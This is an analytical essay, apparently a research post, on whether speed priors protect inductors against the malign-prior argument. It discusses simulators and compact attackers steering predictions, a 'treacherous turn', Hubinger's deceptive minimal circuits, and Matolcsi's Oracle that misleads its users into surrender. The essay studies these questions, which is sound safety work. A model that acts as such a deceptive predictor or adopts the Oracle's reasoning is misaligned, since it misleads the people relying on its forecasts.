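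This estimate limits what anyone could compute, but it doesn't single out the simulators. Suppose their program is 128 bits long, as Xu guesses, and takes 2^200 steps. Levin search would reach it after about 2^328 steps, well within the commenter's limit. A more realistic budget of 2^100 steps, or about 40,000 years at 10^18 steps per second, would fall far short. It would also miss any honest hypothesis with a penalty above 100 bits.

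*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* applies the same idea to a different kind of attack. Aliens might build real planets that resemble the Earth, which the post calls zoos, to mislead an inductor that reasons about where in the universe it is. Ideally, an inductor predicting what a person in a sealed room will write would model only the person and the room. A speed prior favors this model because the zoo hypothesis requires a large surrounding universe. According to the post, a speed prior still probably wouldn't be enough, since a program could reason abstractly about whether the Earth is in a zoo. A commenter asks whether such a program would still have to simulate the aliens to know what they would make the person write, and doubts that an Earth controlled by aliens could ever have more weight than an uncontrolled one.

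### Why brute-force search saves nothing under Kt

So far, the supporters' case depends on the impression that universes take a very long time to run. A short calculation gives part of that case stronger support.

Suppose the inductor's data could come from any of 2^n places, so that an address of n bits picks out the right camera. An honest program can contain the address. Another program could contain a test that recognizes the right place, such as "someone here is using an inductor to make an important decision", and apply it to one place after another. If the test is k bits long and takes s steps each time, the search takes up to 2^n × s steps. Leaving out whatever the two programs share, the penalties under Kt are:

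- Program that contains the address: n + log t, where t is its running time.
- Program that searches: k + n + log s.

Leaving out the address saves the second program n bits of length, but the search adds n bits to its time penalty. If testing a place takes about as long as predicting the data from it, then s = t and the program that searches is worse by k bits. Including part of the address and searching for the rest doesn't help, because each omitted bit doubles the number of places to search.

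For example, if n is 100, k is 30, and s and t are both 2^40 steps, the search takes 2^140 steps.

| Penalty in bits | Contains the address | Searches | Program with more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 100 | 30 | searches, by a factor of 2^70 |
| Kt prior | 100 + 40 = 140 | 30 + 140 = 170 | contains the address, by a factor of 2^30 |
| Schmidhuber's prior | 200 + 40 = 240 | 60 + 140 = 200 | searches, by a factor of 2^40 |

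Schmidhuber's prior favours searching for a location over specifying its address, because it counts program length twice. A 100-bit address adds 200 bits to the penalty, while a search through 2^100 places adds only 100.

The simulators' survey is a search of this kind. Suppose that 2^20 of the 2^100 places contain inductors worth influencing. The universal prior does not penalize computation time, so the simulators can examine every place and choose one of these inductors at random. They choose any particular one with probability 2^(−20), so aiming at it adds 20 bits, whereas writing out its address would add 100. The anthropic update and the focus on important decisions account for the 80-bit difference.

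Under Kt, examining all 2^100 places adds at least 100 bits if nothing else in the simulators' program takes as long. The random choice adds another 20, for a total of at least 120. The simulators would do better to examine a random sample of 2^80 places, which should contain about one suitable inductor. The chance that it is the intended one is about 2^(−20), so the total is 80 + 20 = 100 bits, the same as for the written address.

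However, the program has to run the simulators' universe anyway. If evolution takes 2^200 steps, a survey of 2^140 steps adds almost nothing to the total, so the simulators do save their 80 bits. They still lose to a fast hypothesis without simulators, because the time penalty for evolution is 200 bits. More generally, a program that examines N places one by one takes at least N steps, so its time penalty is at least log N bits, which is also the most that the search can save on the length of an address.

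### What the case has to assume

Every program that prints the data in a finite time has some weight under a speed prior, so excluding the simulators can only mean making their weight small compared with that of an honest hypothesis. If the simulators' share of the total weight is 2^(−30) when they turn treacherous, they can change the probability of any outcome by at most about one in a billion, which would be enough protection for almost any decision.

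A speed prior might also help even if it left the simulators' hypotheses slightly ahead of the honest one. One proposed safeguard lets a system act only when all hypotheses with a non-negligible share of the weight agree. A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* points out that this fails if the simulators' hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the weight, so the honest hypothesis needs to be within about 30 bits of theirs. A speed prior that brought it within that range could make the safeguard work, provided it was practical for the system to stop and ask whenever the hypotheses disagreed.

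The case needs an honest hypothesis that avoids most of the simulators' running time. If the honest program also runs a universe for 2^200 steps before it reaches the camera, both programs have a time penalty of 200 bits, and the simulators' 80-bit saving puts them ahead again. Supporters therefore have to rely on something like a rough model of the camera and its surroundings. The model also has to be accurate, because if it loses just 0.01 bits more per observation than the simulators do, it will lose a 100-bit lead after 10,000 observations. The assumption that a model can be both this fast and this accurate seems to me the weakest point in the case, since supporters mostly take it for granted.

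The calculation also covers only attackers that have to evolve in a universe. The commenter who thought time and memory penalties mostly defeat the argument conceded that efficient programs could also contain dangerous goal-directed reasoners, and that simulated aliens are only one example of these.

Finally, the argument works only if the simulators have no good shortcuts for the search. If testing a place were the only way to learn anything about it, no ordinary algorithm could do much better than trying the places one by one. But real universes have regularities, and someone who understands them can rule out most places without testing them. A search that needed 2^50 tests instead of 2^100 would cut the search penalty by 50 bits. In the example with the 30-bit test, the searching program would then beat the written address by 20 bits, even under Kt.

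## The reply that simulators can use cheap, targeted approximations

Simulators may not need to run other universes in full and test places one at a time, although the case for speed priors mostly assumes that they do. An inductor receives one stream of data, perhaps from one camera, and the simulators only have to predict that stream about as well as their best rival does. They could simulate only a small part of the inductor's world, replace some simulation with statistics about typical civilizations, or invent fast prediction algorithms. These methods save very different amounts of computation, and the last is the most important.

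### Small regions and typical civilizations

Suppose the camera stands in a sealed room. The room and its contents have roughly 10^29 atoms, and the observable universe has roughly 10^80. If the number of steps is proportional to the number of atoms, simulating only the room takes 10^51 times fewer steps, which lowers that part of the time penalty by about 170 bits. Simulating one year instead of 13.8 billion lowers it by another 34 bits.

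Wei Dai points out that the simulators can also stop each simulation soon after they have intervened in it and use the same computers for another one. This helps a civilization with a limited number of computers, but it does little under a speed prior, which still penalizes the program that runs their universe for every step already taken.

Simulating a small region, such as a room, requires specifying what is in it. An honest program that starts with the room needs a description of it, and even a rough one may be long. The simulators could work out the contents from the history of the inductor's universe, but then they would have to simulate that history, at least roughly.

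Simulators looking for inductors worth influencing can replace much of their survey with statistics. In Christiano's illustration, humans are the simulators. They discover that their physics is a Turing machine with 22 states and study a vast number of simulated civilizations to learn which kinds of machine people use to define universal priors. Perhaps one civilization in a million uses Turing machines. If they have the resources, they simulate universes and pick important inductors at random. If they don't, which Christiano thinks more likely, they treat the question as a scientific project and spend billions of years on it.

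In a review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy uses the term "metacosmology" for the study of which universes with simple laws produce intelligent life, and what kinds of minds and civilizations arise there. Nobody could predict any one of these universes in detail, but it might be possible to estimate some averages over all of them. Kosoy concludes that the attack doesn't depend on unlimited computation and could also work against a speed prior. A predictor capable of metacosmology could estimate what simulators want without running their universe. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* similarly suggests that a hypothesis could apply something like a logical inductor to the laws of physics. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them.

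The simulators can learn from averages which kinds of inductor exist and when people tend to rely on them, but not what one particular camera will record. Each bit of detail they have to guess halves their chance of matching the data, so it adds a bit to their loss, just as an extra bit of program would.

### Christiano's argument from n and N

In 2019, Cohen proposed BoMAI, an AI design that answers questions in separate episodes. Its prior penalizes each model of the world for the computation it uses per episode, which Cohen hoped would exclude simulators. Wei Dai and Christiano both objected that the penalty might help simulators instead.

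In his version of the objection, Christiano supposes that the laws of physics take n bits to specify and that a good, fast approximation takes N bits, where N is much larger than n. A program that contains the approximation needs N bits for it, but simulators who start with the laws need only n bits because they can work out the approximation by reasoning. Scientists do the same when they learn a compact theory and use it to design a complicated program that runs quickly.

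Wei Dai gives the analogy of a robot stranded on a planet without technology and asks for the shortest program that would get it to another star. A program that listed solutions to every problem along the way would be extremely long. The shortest program is probably a general intelligence that has some reason to travel and solves the problems as they come up.

These invented numbers show how much this could matter. Let n be 1,000 and N be 10,000, and suppose the approximation runs in 2^60 steps. The exact laws take much longer, because the known general methods for simulating quantum physics on an ordinary computer take exponentially more steps as the number of particles grows. Suppose they take 2^20,000 steps, which is a modest figure. Suppose also that the simulators' own universe takes 128 bits to describe, which is Xu's guess, and 2^200 steps to produce them, and that they then take 2^150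 steps to work out the approximation. The table leaves out the bits for locating the camera.

| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Steps | Penalty under Kt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact laws of the inductor's universe | 1,000 | 2^20,000 | 21,000 |
| Approximation written out in full | 10,000 | 2^60 | 10,060 |
| Simulators who deduce the approximation | 128 + 1,000 | about 2^200 | 1,328 |

The simulators need the 1,000 bits to pick this universe out of all the others they might target, though the anthropic update could lower that figure. Their deduction adds 2^150 steps, which is negligible beside 2^200.

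Under the universal prior, the exact laws would have a penalty of 1,000 bits and the simulators 1,128, so the honest hypothesis would be favored by 128 bits. Under Kt, the simulators are favored by 8,732 bits. The time penalty shifts the balance toward the simulators because it excludes the short honest program and leaves only a long one as the alternative.

The simulators keep this lead until their deduction takes 2^8,932 steps, at which point their penalty reaches 10,060 bits. Blind search would exceed that limit, because testing every possible 10,000-bit approximation would take 2^10,000 tests and raise their penalty to at least 11,128 bits. The simulators therefore gain only if reasoning finds a good approximation much faster than trial and error does, which seems likely given how scientists find approximations.

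The size of N is less certain. Cohen guessed that any efficient approximation of quantum physics would have "a concise and lovely mathematical description", shorter than a description of whatever approximation a life form in the Game of Life would devise. Wei Dai doubted that an efficient approximation exists for quantum physics in general, but thought that tricks probably exist for speeding up the simulation of a human mind. In the example, the simulators lose if N is below 1,268. That leaves the honest side only 268 bits, or about 34 characters of ordinary text, to turn exact laws into a fast approximation.

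A dispute in the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* bears on whether such a short approximation is realistic. One commenter favours an inductor that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. Another replies that a time limit will usually exclude our own universe, which is "insanely compute inefficient". The first answers that scientists don't run exact simulations either, and that most science outside particle physics consists of finding better approximations. The second responds that scientists count only the complexity of the theory itself when they compare theories, and that nobody thinks worse of the theory of evolution because biologists need many different approximations to work out its consequences. A speed prior penalizes those approximations if an honest program has to contain them, so it departs from ordinary scientific practice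 just where Christiano's argument applies.

### Cohen's replies

Cohen's main reply was that Christiano had compared a posterior with a prior. Scientists observe the world before they choose an approximation, so their choice is better than one based on a prior alone. A speed prior also improves once it is updated on the same data. Cohen described the speed prior as carrying out in full the search for fast approximations that scientists carry out with shortcuts.

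Christiano answered that this reasoning isn't an update on data. The scientists use data to learn the laws, but they then judge an approximation by working out how closely it follows those laws, without having to test it against each observation. Such reasoning would rank approximations better than a speed prior does, even before any data arrived.

Christiano's argument is the stronger one here. In the example, the simulators use the same approximation that the long honest program contains, so both make the same predictions and every observation changes their weights by the same factor. More data can raise the honest program above less accurate programs, as Cohen says, but it can't close the 8,732-bit gap between the honest program and the simulators.

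Cohen then looked for honest programs that could also start from n bits. One could consist of the laws plus a short instruction to find the best approximation that runs within a much smaller number of steps, which would keep the program's length close to n. Christiano objected that finding the best approximation by brute force would take so long that a speed prior would give the program almost no weight. With the numbers above, the search alone would add at least 10,000 bits.

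Cohen also suggested using a quicker search procedure and accepting the first approximation that is good enough. If the procedure also needs 2^150 steps, the program's penalty is 1,150 bits plus the procedure's length, so the program beats the simulators if the procedure is shorter than 178 bits. Christiano asked for an example that no goal-directed reasoner would beat on both length and speed. Cohen had no specific algorithm to offer, but argued that the powerful algorithms humans have found useful tend to have short descriptions, and that a powerful heuristic search might too.

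The honest side therefore has a plausible candidate but no proof that it exists. Christiano accepted that a speed prior contains a short program that does science, so the inductor avoids the N-bit penalty. But the best such program may itself be an agent with goals, and that agent need not have evolved in a simulated universe.

### Which calculations are expensive

Christiano had discussed the simulators' computing needs a year earlier with the pseudonymous X4vier (2018), who wrote *Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign*. Christiano first said that the simulators wouldn't need very much computation in total, because they could run the inductor's world once, collect the camera's data and send it through many output channels.

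X4vier replied that the simulators have to do more than predict the data. They also have to survey other universes, and perhaps simulate their own, to find suitable output channels. This gains them only a small influence, shared with rivals, over somebody's beliefs, so they might prefer to use their computing power to simulate happy copies of themselves.

Christiano admitted thinking about the wrong part of the work and agreed that the original post hadn't argued that simulators could do the rest. The simulators' own physics seemed a lesser problem. If it were too hard to work out in 90% of universes, the simulators' hypotheses as a group would lose only a factor of ten in weight, or about 3.3 bits. Christiano also thought that if few civilizations tried to influence the prior, each could gain a lot by trying, so more would try until simulators controlled most of the weight.

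Christiano expected exact histories to pose the greatest difficulty. Suppose that knowing precisely what happened in the inductor's world greatly helps predict the camera's data, and that only a simulation requiring a very large amount of computation can supply this knowledge. Simulators who rely on approximations would then predict noticeably worse than a program that runs the exact laws. Christiano conceded that the universal prior could turn out to be benign once updated on real data.

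The concession is limited because people who only reason about what the universal prior would predict can't run the exact history either. They can't tell an accurate simulation from a slightly inaccurate one any better than the simulators can, so they might still take the simulators seriously. Christiano also suspected that the difficulty wouldn't matter much, because some universes are vastly larger than others, and a few inhabitants of the largest ones might be willing to use the computation needed to produce exact histories of small ones.

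A speed prior makes help from very large universes less useful, because it penalizes programs for the steps needed to run those universes for long enough. But it can also remove the honest program that the concession relies on. Suppose that, over all the data in the earlier example, any hypothesis that uses the approximation instead of the exact history loses 5,000 bits more than the exact laws do.

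| Penalty plus extra loss, in bits | Universal prior | Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact laws | 1,000 | 21,000 |
| Approximation written out in full | 15,000 | 15,060 |
| Simulators who deduce the approximation | 6,128 | 6,328 |

The exact laws now rank first by a wide margin under the universal prior but last under Kt. They would also rank first under Kt if running them took only 2^400 steps, because their penalty would then be 1,400 bits. So histories that need a lot of computation protect a speed prior only if they need too much for the simulators but not too much for an honest program. That range is narrow if both have to run the same physics.

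### Approximating an inductor that nobody can run

The simulators may also need to know something about the inductor. If the inductor uses the universal prior, they can study only an approximation of it, a difficulty that *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raised in 2024. One approximation is to run every program below a certain length for a certain number of steps. Such approximations approach the universal prior as the number of steps and the length limit increase, but nostalgebraist doubts that this helps much, since no program can compute how close they are at any given time.

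One commenter argued that theorists often study an ideal case and correct for small errors later. nostalgebraist replied that in applied mathematics, a tiny extra effect makes only a tiny difference to the result in some problems but changes it completely in others. For example, the layer of slow air around an aircraft wing is very thin, but a calculation that leaves it out gives badly wrong forces on the wing.

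nostalgebraist thinks the simulators face a problem of the second sort. Their approximate inductor has to consider an approximate version of the simulators, who study a still rougher inductor, and so on. The errors at each level affect the level above. Nobody has worked out whether they stay small or grow until the simulators' conclusions are worthless.

The commenter replied that rough models often work well in problems like this. A chess program has to consider what its opponent will expect it to do several moves later, but it can play well even if it assumes that both sides will move at random beyond a certain depth. A different commenter saw a risk of paradox. If simulators learn what the inductor will predict and change their behaviour in response, the prediction may no longer be right. Randomized predictions can avoid the contradiction, but the only consistent message might then be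 random noise. The defender of the argument answered that some situations have few consistent outcomes. If only 2 of 2^100 possible actions are consistent, knowing that the action is one of those two already conveys 99 bits. Neither had a formal model, though both wanted one.

The chess example makes it hard to believe that approximation must always fail, but it doesn't show that simulators could steer an inductor precisely. Simulators would need to be right about one decision in one world, whereas a chess program can recover from a bad guess on its next move.

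### The cost of simulating an inductor that uses a speed prior

Speed priors are computable, so simulators could in principle copy an inductor that uses one. Filan and colleagues don't discuss simulators, but the derivation below uses their theorems on the computation times of speed priors to work out how much computation this would take.

For Schmidhuber's prior, their method takes at least about 1/S(x) steps, where S(x) is the weight the prior gives to the data x. Simulators who ran the method would incur a time penalty equal to the base-2 logarithm of that number of steps. For the Kt prior, the method needs about 2/S_Kt(x) phases of FAST. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so the time penalty is about 2/S_Kt(x) bits.

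In this example, the hard data are 1,000 bits with no pattern that a program could use, and the easy data are bits that an honest 100-bit program prints in 2^60 steps. The table ignores small terms and any slowdown from running the calculation inside a simulated universe.

| Penalty in bits | Schmidhuber's prior | Kt prior |
|---|---|---|
| Exact simulation, hard data | about 2,000 | over 2^1,000 |
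| Program that simply contains the hard data | about 2,010 | about 1,010 |
| Exact simulation, easy data | about 260 | about 2^161 |
| Honest program for the easy data | 260 | 160 |

The figures for exact simulation include only running time. Under Schmidhuber's prior, a 128-bit program's length would add another 256 bits, so the simulators would fall well behind in every case.

Forecasting the next bit takes somewhat more computation, because the simulators need the weights of both possible continuations. After n bits of data, a program that prints the expected data and then departs from them can use about 2 log n bits to specify where it departs. Those bits count twice in Schmidhuber's prior, so after a million bits of easy data the less likely continuation has about 80 bits less weight, and the method has to run correspondingly longer to estimate it.

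The same reasoning limits how much such simulators could influence the inductor, whatever the data. If a program of length |q| computes Schmidhuber's prior on x by this method before it prints its next bit, it has used at least about 1/S(x) steps, so its weight is at most about 2^(−2|q|) × S(x). Dividing by S(x) shows that it can contribute at most about 2^(−2|q|) to the probability of the next bit. For a program of 128 bits, that is 2^(−256), which is too small to affect any decision. Under the Kt prior, the contribution would be even smaller.

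These limits apply to one method, and a better one might exist. Filan and colleagues proved only that no method runs in polynomial time on every string. A method that took n^(log n) steps would be consistent with that result. For a million bits of data, it would take 2^400 steps, so its time penalty would be 400 bits, compared with about two million for the known method on hard data under Schmidhuber's prior.

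Simulators may have little reason to copy the inductor. A successful inductor predicts roughly what will happen, so anyone who can predict the camera's data knows roughly what the inductor will forecast. To attack, the simulators mainly need to know which prior the user chose and when a forecast will matter, and they can estimate both from statistics. They would need the inductor's exact probabilities only if the user's behaviour depended on small differences between forecasts. However, these shortcuts don't reduce the 2^200 steps that their universe takes to produce simulators.

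## The reply that compact attackers need no simulated universe

An attacker does not need to have evolved to carry out a treacherous turn. In Christiano's original argument, the simulated universe matters because it supplies goal-directed reasoners for very few bits. A compact attacker is a hypothesis that contains such a reasoner directly. If its program is short enough, it does not need to simulate a universe in which the reasoner and its civilization evolve.

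A universe takes few bits to describe but an enormous number of steps to run. A directly written reasoner probably takes more bits, because its code has to contain whatever evolution would otherwise have produced, but it can start thinking almost at once. The universal prior doesn't penalise running time, so it favours the universe. A speed prior can reverse this order. Under Kt, an attacker that needs 2^60 steps instead of 2^200 can be 140 bits longer and still have the same weight. The time penalty might therefore exclude universe-simulating hypotheses, as its supporters hope, and still leave an agent as the inductor's leading hypothesis.

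### An agent that runs natively

Wei Dai raised this possibility in the comments on Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), the post that presented BoMAI. BoMAI's prior multiplies a model's weight by a number β, between 0 and 1, for every step of computation the model may use in an episode. A smaller β penalizes computation more. If β is close to 0, the best model copies random bits to its output, because anything else takes too long. If β is close to 1, a model can simulate a whole universe with life in it without too large a penalty. For some values in between, Dai expected the best model to be "a directly coded AGI", an artificial general intelligence that runs on the machine itself and can choose whatever prediction algorithm works best.

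Dai's stranded robot fits this case better than it fits the simulators, because nobody has to simulate a robot's evolution to run its program.

Cohen replied that an agent that can run any algorithm should run each one more slowly than a specialized program would, because a universal machine takes several steps to imitate one step of a machine built for a single task. How much this matters depends on the penalty. A twofold slowdown adds only one bit under Kt, but under BoMAI's original prior it squares the factor by which the penalty reduces the model's weight, which can leave the model with almost no weight.

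Christiano thought the agent could avoid the slowdown. Every hypothesis runs on some universal machine, so an agent could write its prediction algorithm in that machine's language and hand over control. Even evolved simulators could do this if their physics contained something like a software bug that let them run code on the underlying machine. The only remaining slowdown would be the agent's own thinking time. Christiano accepted that this thinking time probably excludes "crazy alien civilizations" but agreed with Dai that it probably doesn't exclude "simpler scientists".

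Some machines don't allow the trick. Dai pointed out that the programming language C has no built-in way to run a piece of text as a C program at full speed. In BoMAI each model is a separate Turing machine with fixed rules, so an agent inside one can't add new rules. Dai suggested instead building the most heavily used part of the prediction algorithm into the agent's code from the start. Programs often spend most of their time in one inner loop, so this could recover most of the lost speed. Cohen objected that every part built in this way makes the agent's code longer.

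Cohen's point about overhead is serious for BoMAI but matters much less under the Kt prior, where the agent's chances depend mainly on the length of its program.

### An inductor that only reasons about attackers

Kosoy's review of Xu's post describes a version of the problem in which the inductor doesn't have to run an attacker. In Kosoy's view, the problem requires only a bias towards simple explanations, hypotheses framed around the agent's own observations, and enough reasoning power for metacosmology, the study of life in simple universes. Any powerful agent needs a bias towards simplicity, so Kosoy expects the problem to affect neural networks as well as speed priors.

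Kosoy illustrates this with a story about wizards who summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being soon understands the local laws of nature. But it also wants a theory that predicts its own observations, and the laws don't explain why it sees the world from this viewpoint rather than that of a milkmaid or a clump of seawater. A theory in which simulators chose the viewpoint would explain this. The being therefore concludes that it is in a simulation, estimates what the simulators want, and starts doing it.

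Kosoy calls agents like this "cartesian" because their hypotheses refer directly to what the agent observes and does. Each hypothesis needs a bridge rule, which specifies how the state of the physical world determines the agent's data. Most of that rule's complexity comes from locating the observation channel, which simulators can specify more simply. In Kosoy's theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism, hypotheses describe the world without a bridge rule. Kosoy says this removes the attackers' "astronomical" advantage but does not eliminate the attackers entirely. Christiano agreed that it would remove one of their advantages, but thought they would keep the one they gain by concentrating on important decisions.

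A compact attacker is an agent that the inductor runs and that works out how to mislead the inductor's user. In Kosoy's version, by contrast, the inductor or one of its hypotheses only estimates what simulators elsewhere would do and predicts their intervention. Such a hypothesis may have no goals of its own and may simply include a false assumption about where it is being run.

A time penalty does little against a hypothesis that reasons about universes without simulating them, because the penalty applies to the steps the hypothesis takes, not the steps those universes would take. Calculating when a star will burn out takes an astronomer far less time than the star takes to burn out.

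Christiano doubted that malign priors would matter much in realistic cases. He argued that if an inductor finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than its user, the user is doing "a terrible job" with the available computing power, since the same power could have made the user's own system that smart. People have other reasons to avoid being so much weaker than the agents in their prior. Kosoy answered that the inductor only reasons about the attacker, which need not waste computing power.

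Christiano accepted that this was less pathological but still found it a bad way to learn. He asked why the inductor should think about how other agents would think about the world when it could learn their lessons directly. Kosoy asked him to suppose that the simulators' preferences explained the exact value of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, and suggested that it would then be rational to reason about the world by reasoning about simulators.

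Kosoy's answer meets the objection about waste, but it makes the problem depend heavily on metacosmology, which nobody has yet developed. One commenter couldn't imagine believing any metacosmological argument with more than 95% confidence. Kosoy thought this was only because people don't know metacosmology, and that successful explanations of physical constants would change their minds. That is possible, but averages over many universes might still be little help in predicting which false forecast to expect.

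### Whether the smallest circuit can contain an agent

A harsh enough penalty might rule out an agent's reasoning. In the discussion of BoMAI, Christiano suggested that a penalty on circuit size might work, because a small circuit could just as well have the results of any general reasoning built in. He had asked about this a year earlier in *Open question* (2018).

A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates with no loops, so each gate operates once per input. The number of gates therefore measures both the length of the description and the amount of computation. Christiano calls an unwanted goal-directed subprogram a "daemon". He asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting a person's behaviour to a given accuracy, can be a daemon.

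He suspected not. A daemon has to work out whether predicting well serves its goals. As long as it is performing well, the answer is always "yes", so a circuit with "yes" wired in would perform equally well with fewer gates, and it could not later switch to "no".

Turning this into a proof is hard, partly because nobody has an exact definition of a daemon and partly because the parts of a circuit can be difficult to separate. In an extreme case, cryptographic scrambling could prevent any efficient procedure from turning the daemon into a smaller circuit that still solves the problem. As one reader correctly noted, a proof needs only to show that a smaller circuit exists, even if nobody could find it efficiently. But such a proof couldn't use the most natural method, which is to show how to build the smaller circuit.

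Another reader compared the problem with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people mostly want things like tasty food and friends, which used to help them do so. A small circuit designed to leave many descendants in the ancestral environment might also pursue food and friends directly, because working out every action from the final aim would take more gates. It would keep pursuing them in a new environment, even where they no longer helped. Christiano's shortcut of wiring in the answer could therefore produce a goal-directed circuit with the wrong goals. Christiano agreed that the point was important, and thought his own argument plausibly covered only agents that predict well as a means to something else.

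### Hubinger's construction

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), the source of the argument that Xu reported, Hubinger argued that under certain assumptions the smallest circuit can be deceptive. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take a varied set of tasks, such as "classify this image, given these labelled examples", and consider the smallest circuit that reaches a required average score on them.
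2. Assume that this circuit learns. For each task, it searches for a good policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and then runs it.
3. Assume that on at least one of the tasks, the search finds a policy that behaves deceptively.
4. Combine the tasks into one large task, which begins by picking one of the original tasks at random and then proceeds exactly as that task would.
5. A circuit reaches the required score on the combined task exactly when it reaches the required average on the original set. The smallest circuit is therefore the same in both cases.
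6. That circuit behaves deceptively when the combined task begins with the bad case, so there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

Hubinger models each task as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible situations, the available actions, the chances of moving from one situation to another, and the rewards. In the combined task, each situation keeps its original actions and rewards, and no action leads from one original task to another.

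The last three steps are mostly routine. They show that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks can be deceptive, so can the smallest circuit for a single task. One commenter observed that these steps never use the meaning of "deceptive", so the proof would work equally well for any other property of a circuit. They also don't use the assumption that the circuit searches. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than it looked, and explained that the assumption about search was there to make the deceptive case plausible. The proof therefore doesn't establish that any real task has a deceptive smallest circuit, because that depends on the two assumptions.

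The AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned the first of them. People train image classifiers because they don't know how to write good ones by hand, but the smallest circuit isn't limited by what people know how to write, so Shah asked why it wouldn't already contain the right policies. Hubinger replied that storing policies takes more gates as the number of tasks grows, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. If, hypothetically, each stored policy took 1,000 gates and a learner took 10 million, the learner would be smaller for any set of more than 10,000 tasks. Hubinger's own example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. Hubinger thought it would be surprising if any method were faster than something like gradient descent, which repeatedly moves downhill.

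Shah accepted that a table of answers fails when the possible inputs are unlimited, but still expected the best circuit to consist of good heuristics that solve the problem directly. Shah thought people learn when they don't know enough to write those heuristics down. Neither side had a proof. An inductor that receives camera data has only one long task, but the data may include new faces, languages and games, each of which is a small learning problem. Storing a separate answer for each would take many gates, so Hubinger's assumption seems reasonable for rich data. However, a learner need not be an agent with goals of its own.

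The other assumption is that this inner learning sometimes produces deception. Hubinger defended it further in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). A quick search tends to settle on whatever is easy to reach, which is often short and simple. The outer penalty may favour speed, but the algorithm that finally makes the predictions would then come from a search that favours simplicity, and Hubinger thinks simplicity favours deceptive agents. Hubinger also gave the possible reply that a simplicity prior could have a similar problem, since the simplest search needn't use the same standard of simplicity as the prior that selected it.

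Christiano later called the 2019 argument that smallest circuits can be deceptive "reasonably convincing". He still saw some hope for time penalties, because the danger may come from the second search, inside the circuit, rather than from the outer search for a small circuit. If someone found a safe search method that worked as well as the unsafe ones, it might be possible to reward a model for using it in its own internal searches. Hubinger calls the problem of getting a model to do this "forwarding the guarantee" and leaves it open.

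The construction doesn't carry over directly to the Kt prior, because programs can use loops and circuits can't. But circuit size penalizes long calculations much more heavily than Kt does. A circuit needs separate gates for each step of a calculation, while Kt adds only one bit each time the number of steps doubles. If the smallest circuits can contain agents, there is little reason to expect Kt to exclude them.

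### An honest predictor that thinks it is simulated

In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) does without both the hostile program and Solomonoff induction. In his story, humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. A neighbouring alien civilization demands territory. People ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve of their decision ten years later if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

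Leaving simulations aside, war looks better than giving in. But a simulation containing only an Oracle and its observations would take little computation. A civilization that wanted to influence Oracles elsewhere could run millions of these for every real Oracle, so the Oracle decides that it is probably in a simulation. It then estimates what the simulators would reward. The aliens' values seem to be more common among civilizations than human values, so the simulators will probably show a contented President if the humans give in. The Oracle forecasts this, and the humans give in and lose their territory.

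Matolcsi identifies two mistakes. First, the Oracle's evidence about simulations differs from other people's. A poor farmer on the border can reasonably doubt that anybody would simulate a farmer's life in detail just to influence an Oracle. Second, the users asked for the wrong quantity. A decision in the real world may affect a large part of a universe, while the same decision in a simulation that uses little compute affects very little, so the users needed probabilities weighted by the stakes. Matolcsi considers this the bigger mistake because it would remain even if the Oracle assumed that the people around it were as real as itself.

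The argument uses Solomonoff's prior only because an infinite universe contains infinitely many Oracles of each kind, which have to be weighted somehow. Matolcsi considers it irrelevant whether life can evolve in very simple Turing machines, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours. It also doesn't matter that nobody can compute the universal prior, because the Oracle only has to make reasonable guesses about what else exists.

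Speed priors don't clearly solve this version. If the Oracle weights possible worlds by a speed prior, the prior penalizes both the simulators' universe and the Oracle's own. When the two universes have similar physics and histories, their time penalties may be nearly equal. If instead the speed prior belongs to an inductor and the Oracle is one of its hypotheses, the penalty applies only to the time the Oracle spends thinking, so the Oracle can give slow universes any amount of weight.

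One commenter objected that these arguments are too informal to trust, since it is easy to make mistakes when estimating complexity by intuition. Matolcsi replied that the ordinary case for thinking we may be in a simulation remains strong, but had little confidence in the further claim that most simulated Oracles exist to influence real ones. The story depends on that claim, because without it the Oracle might believe it was in a simulation and still have no reason to change its forecast.

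### How short an attacker could be

Compact attackers threaten a speed prior only if they are short enough, and no one has calculated how short they can be. Demski's *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018) comes closest to setting a limit on their weight, but Demski calls the argument "very fake".

Demski assumes that an agent can be intelligent only through brute-force search or through built-in knowledge that shortens the search, with each bit of knowledge at most halving the time. Under the Kt prior, halving the time exactly offsets one extra bit of length. The same trade-off applies when a program searches for a camera instead of containing its address. The agent can therefore never outweigh a program that simply contains the answer the agent would have found, but it might have equal weight, which Demski calls "a rather sad conclusion".

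A commenter gave an example of a short method that saves far more time than Demski's assumption allows. Solving a set of linear equations with 1,000 unknowns, each 0 or 1, could take 2^1000 attempts by trying every combination. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, takes roughly a billion steps. If the equations are already available, storing the solution in a program takes 1,000 bits, while computing it takes only a short elimination routine plus about 30 bits of time penalty. It isn't known whether general intelligence depends on methods like this.

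Another commenter tested the assumption on humans. They estimated that the human genome contains about 4 billion bits and that all the neuron firings in human history add only about 120 more, the base-2 logarithm of 10^36. Yet people have written many gigabytes of meaningful text, which brute-force search could not have produced with so little built-in knowledge. Someone replied that the genome could contribute a short learning algorithm, which can produce a lot of organized output. Most of the genome also has nothing to do with the brain.

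The genome is therefore weak evidence about how short an attacker could be. Nobody has ruled out that the shortest reasoner needs only a few hundred bits, or that it needs a billion. With a few hundred, it could be a serious rival to the honest hypotheses considered so far, while with a billion it would lose easily to any of them.

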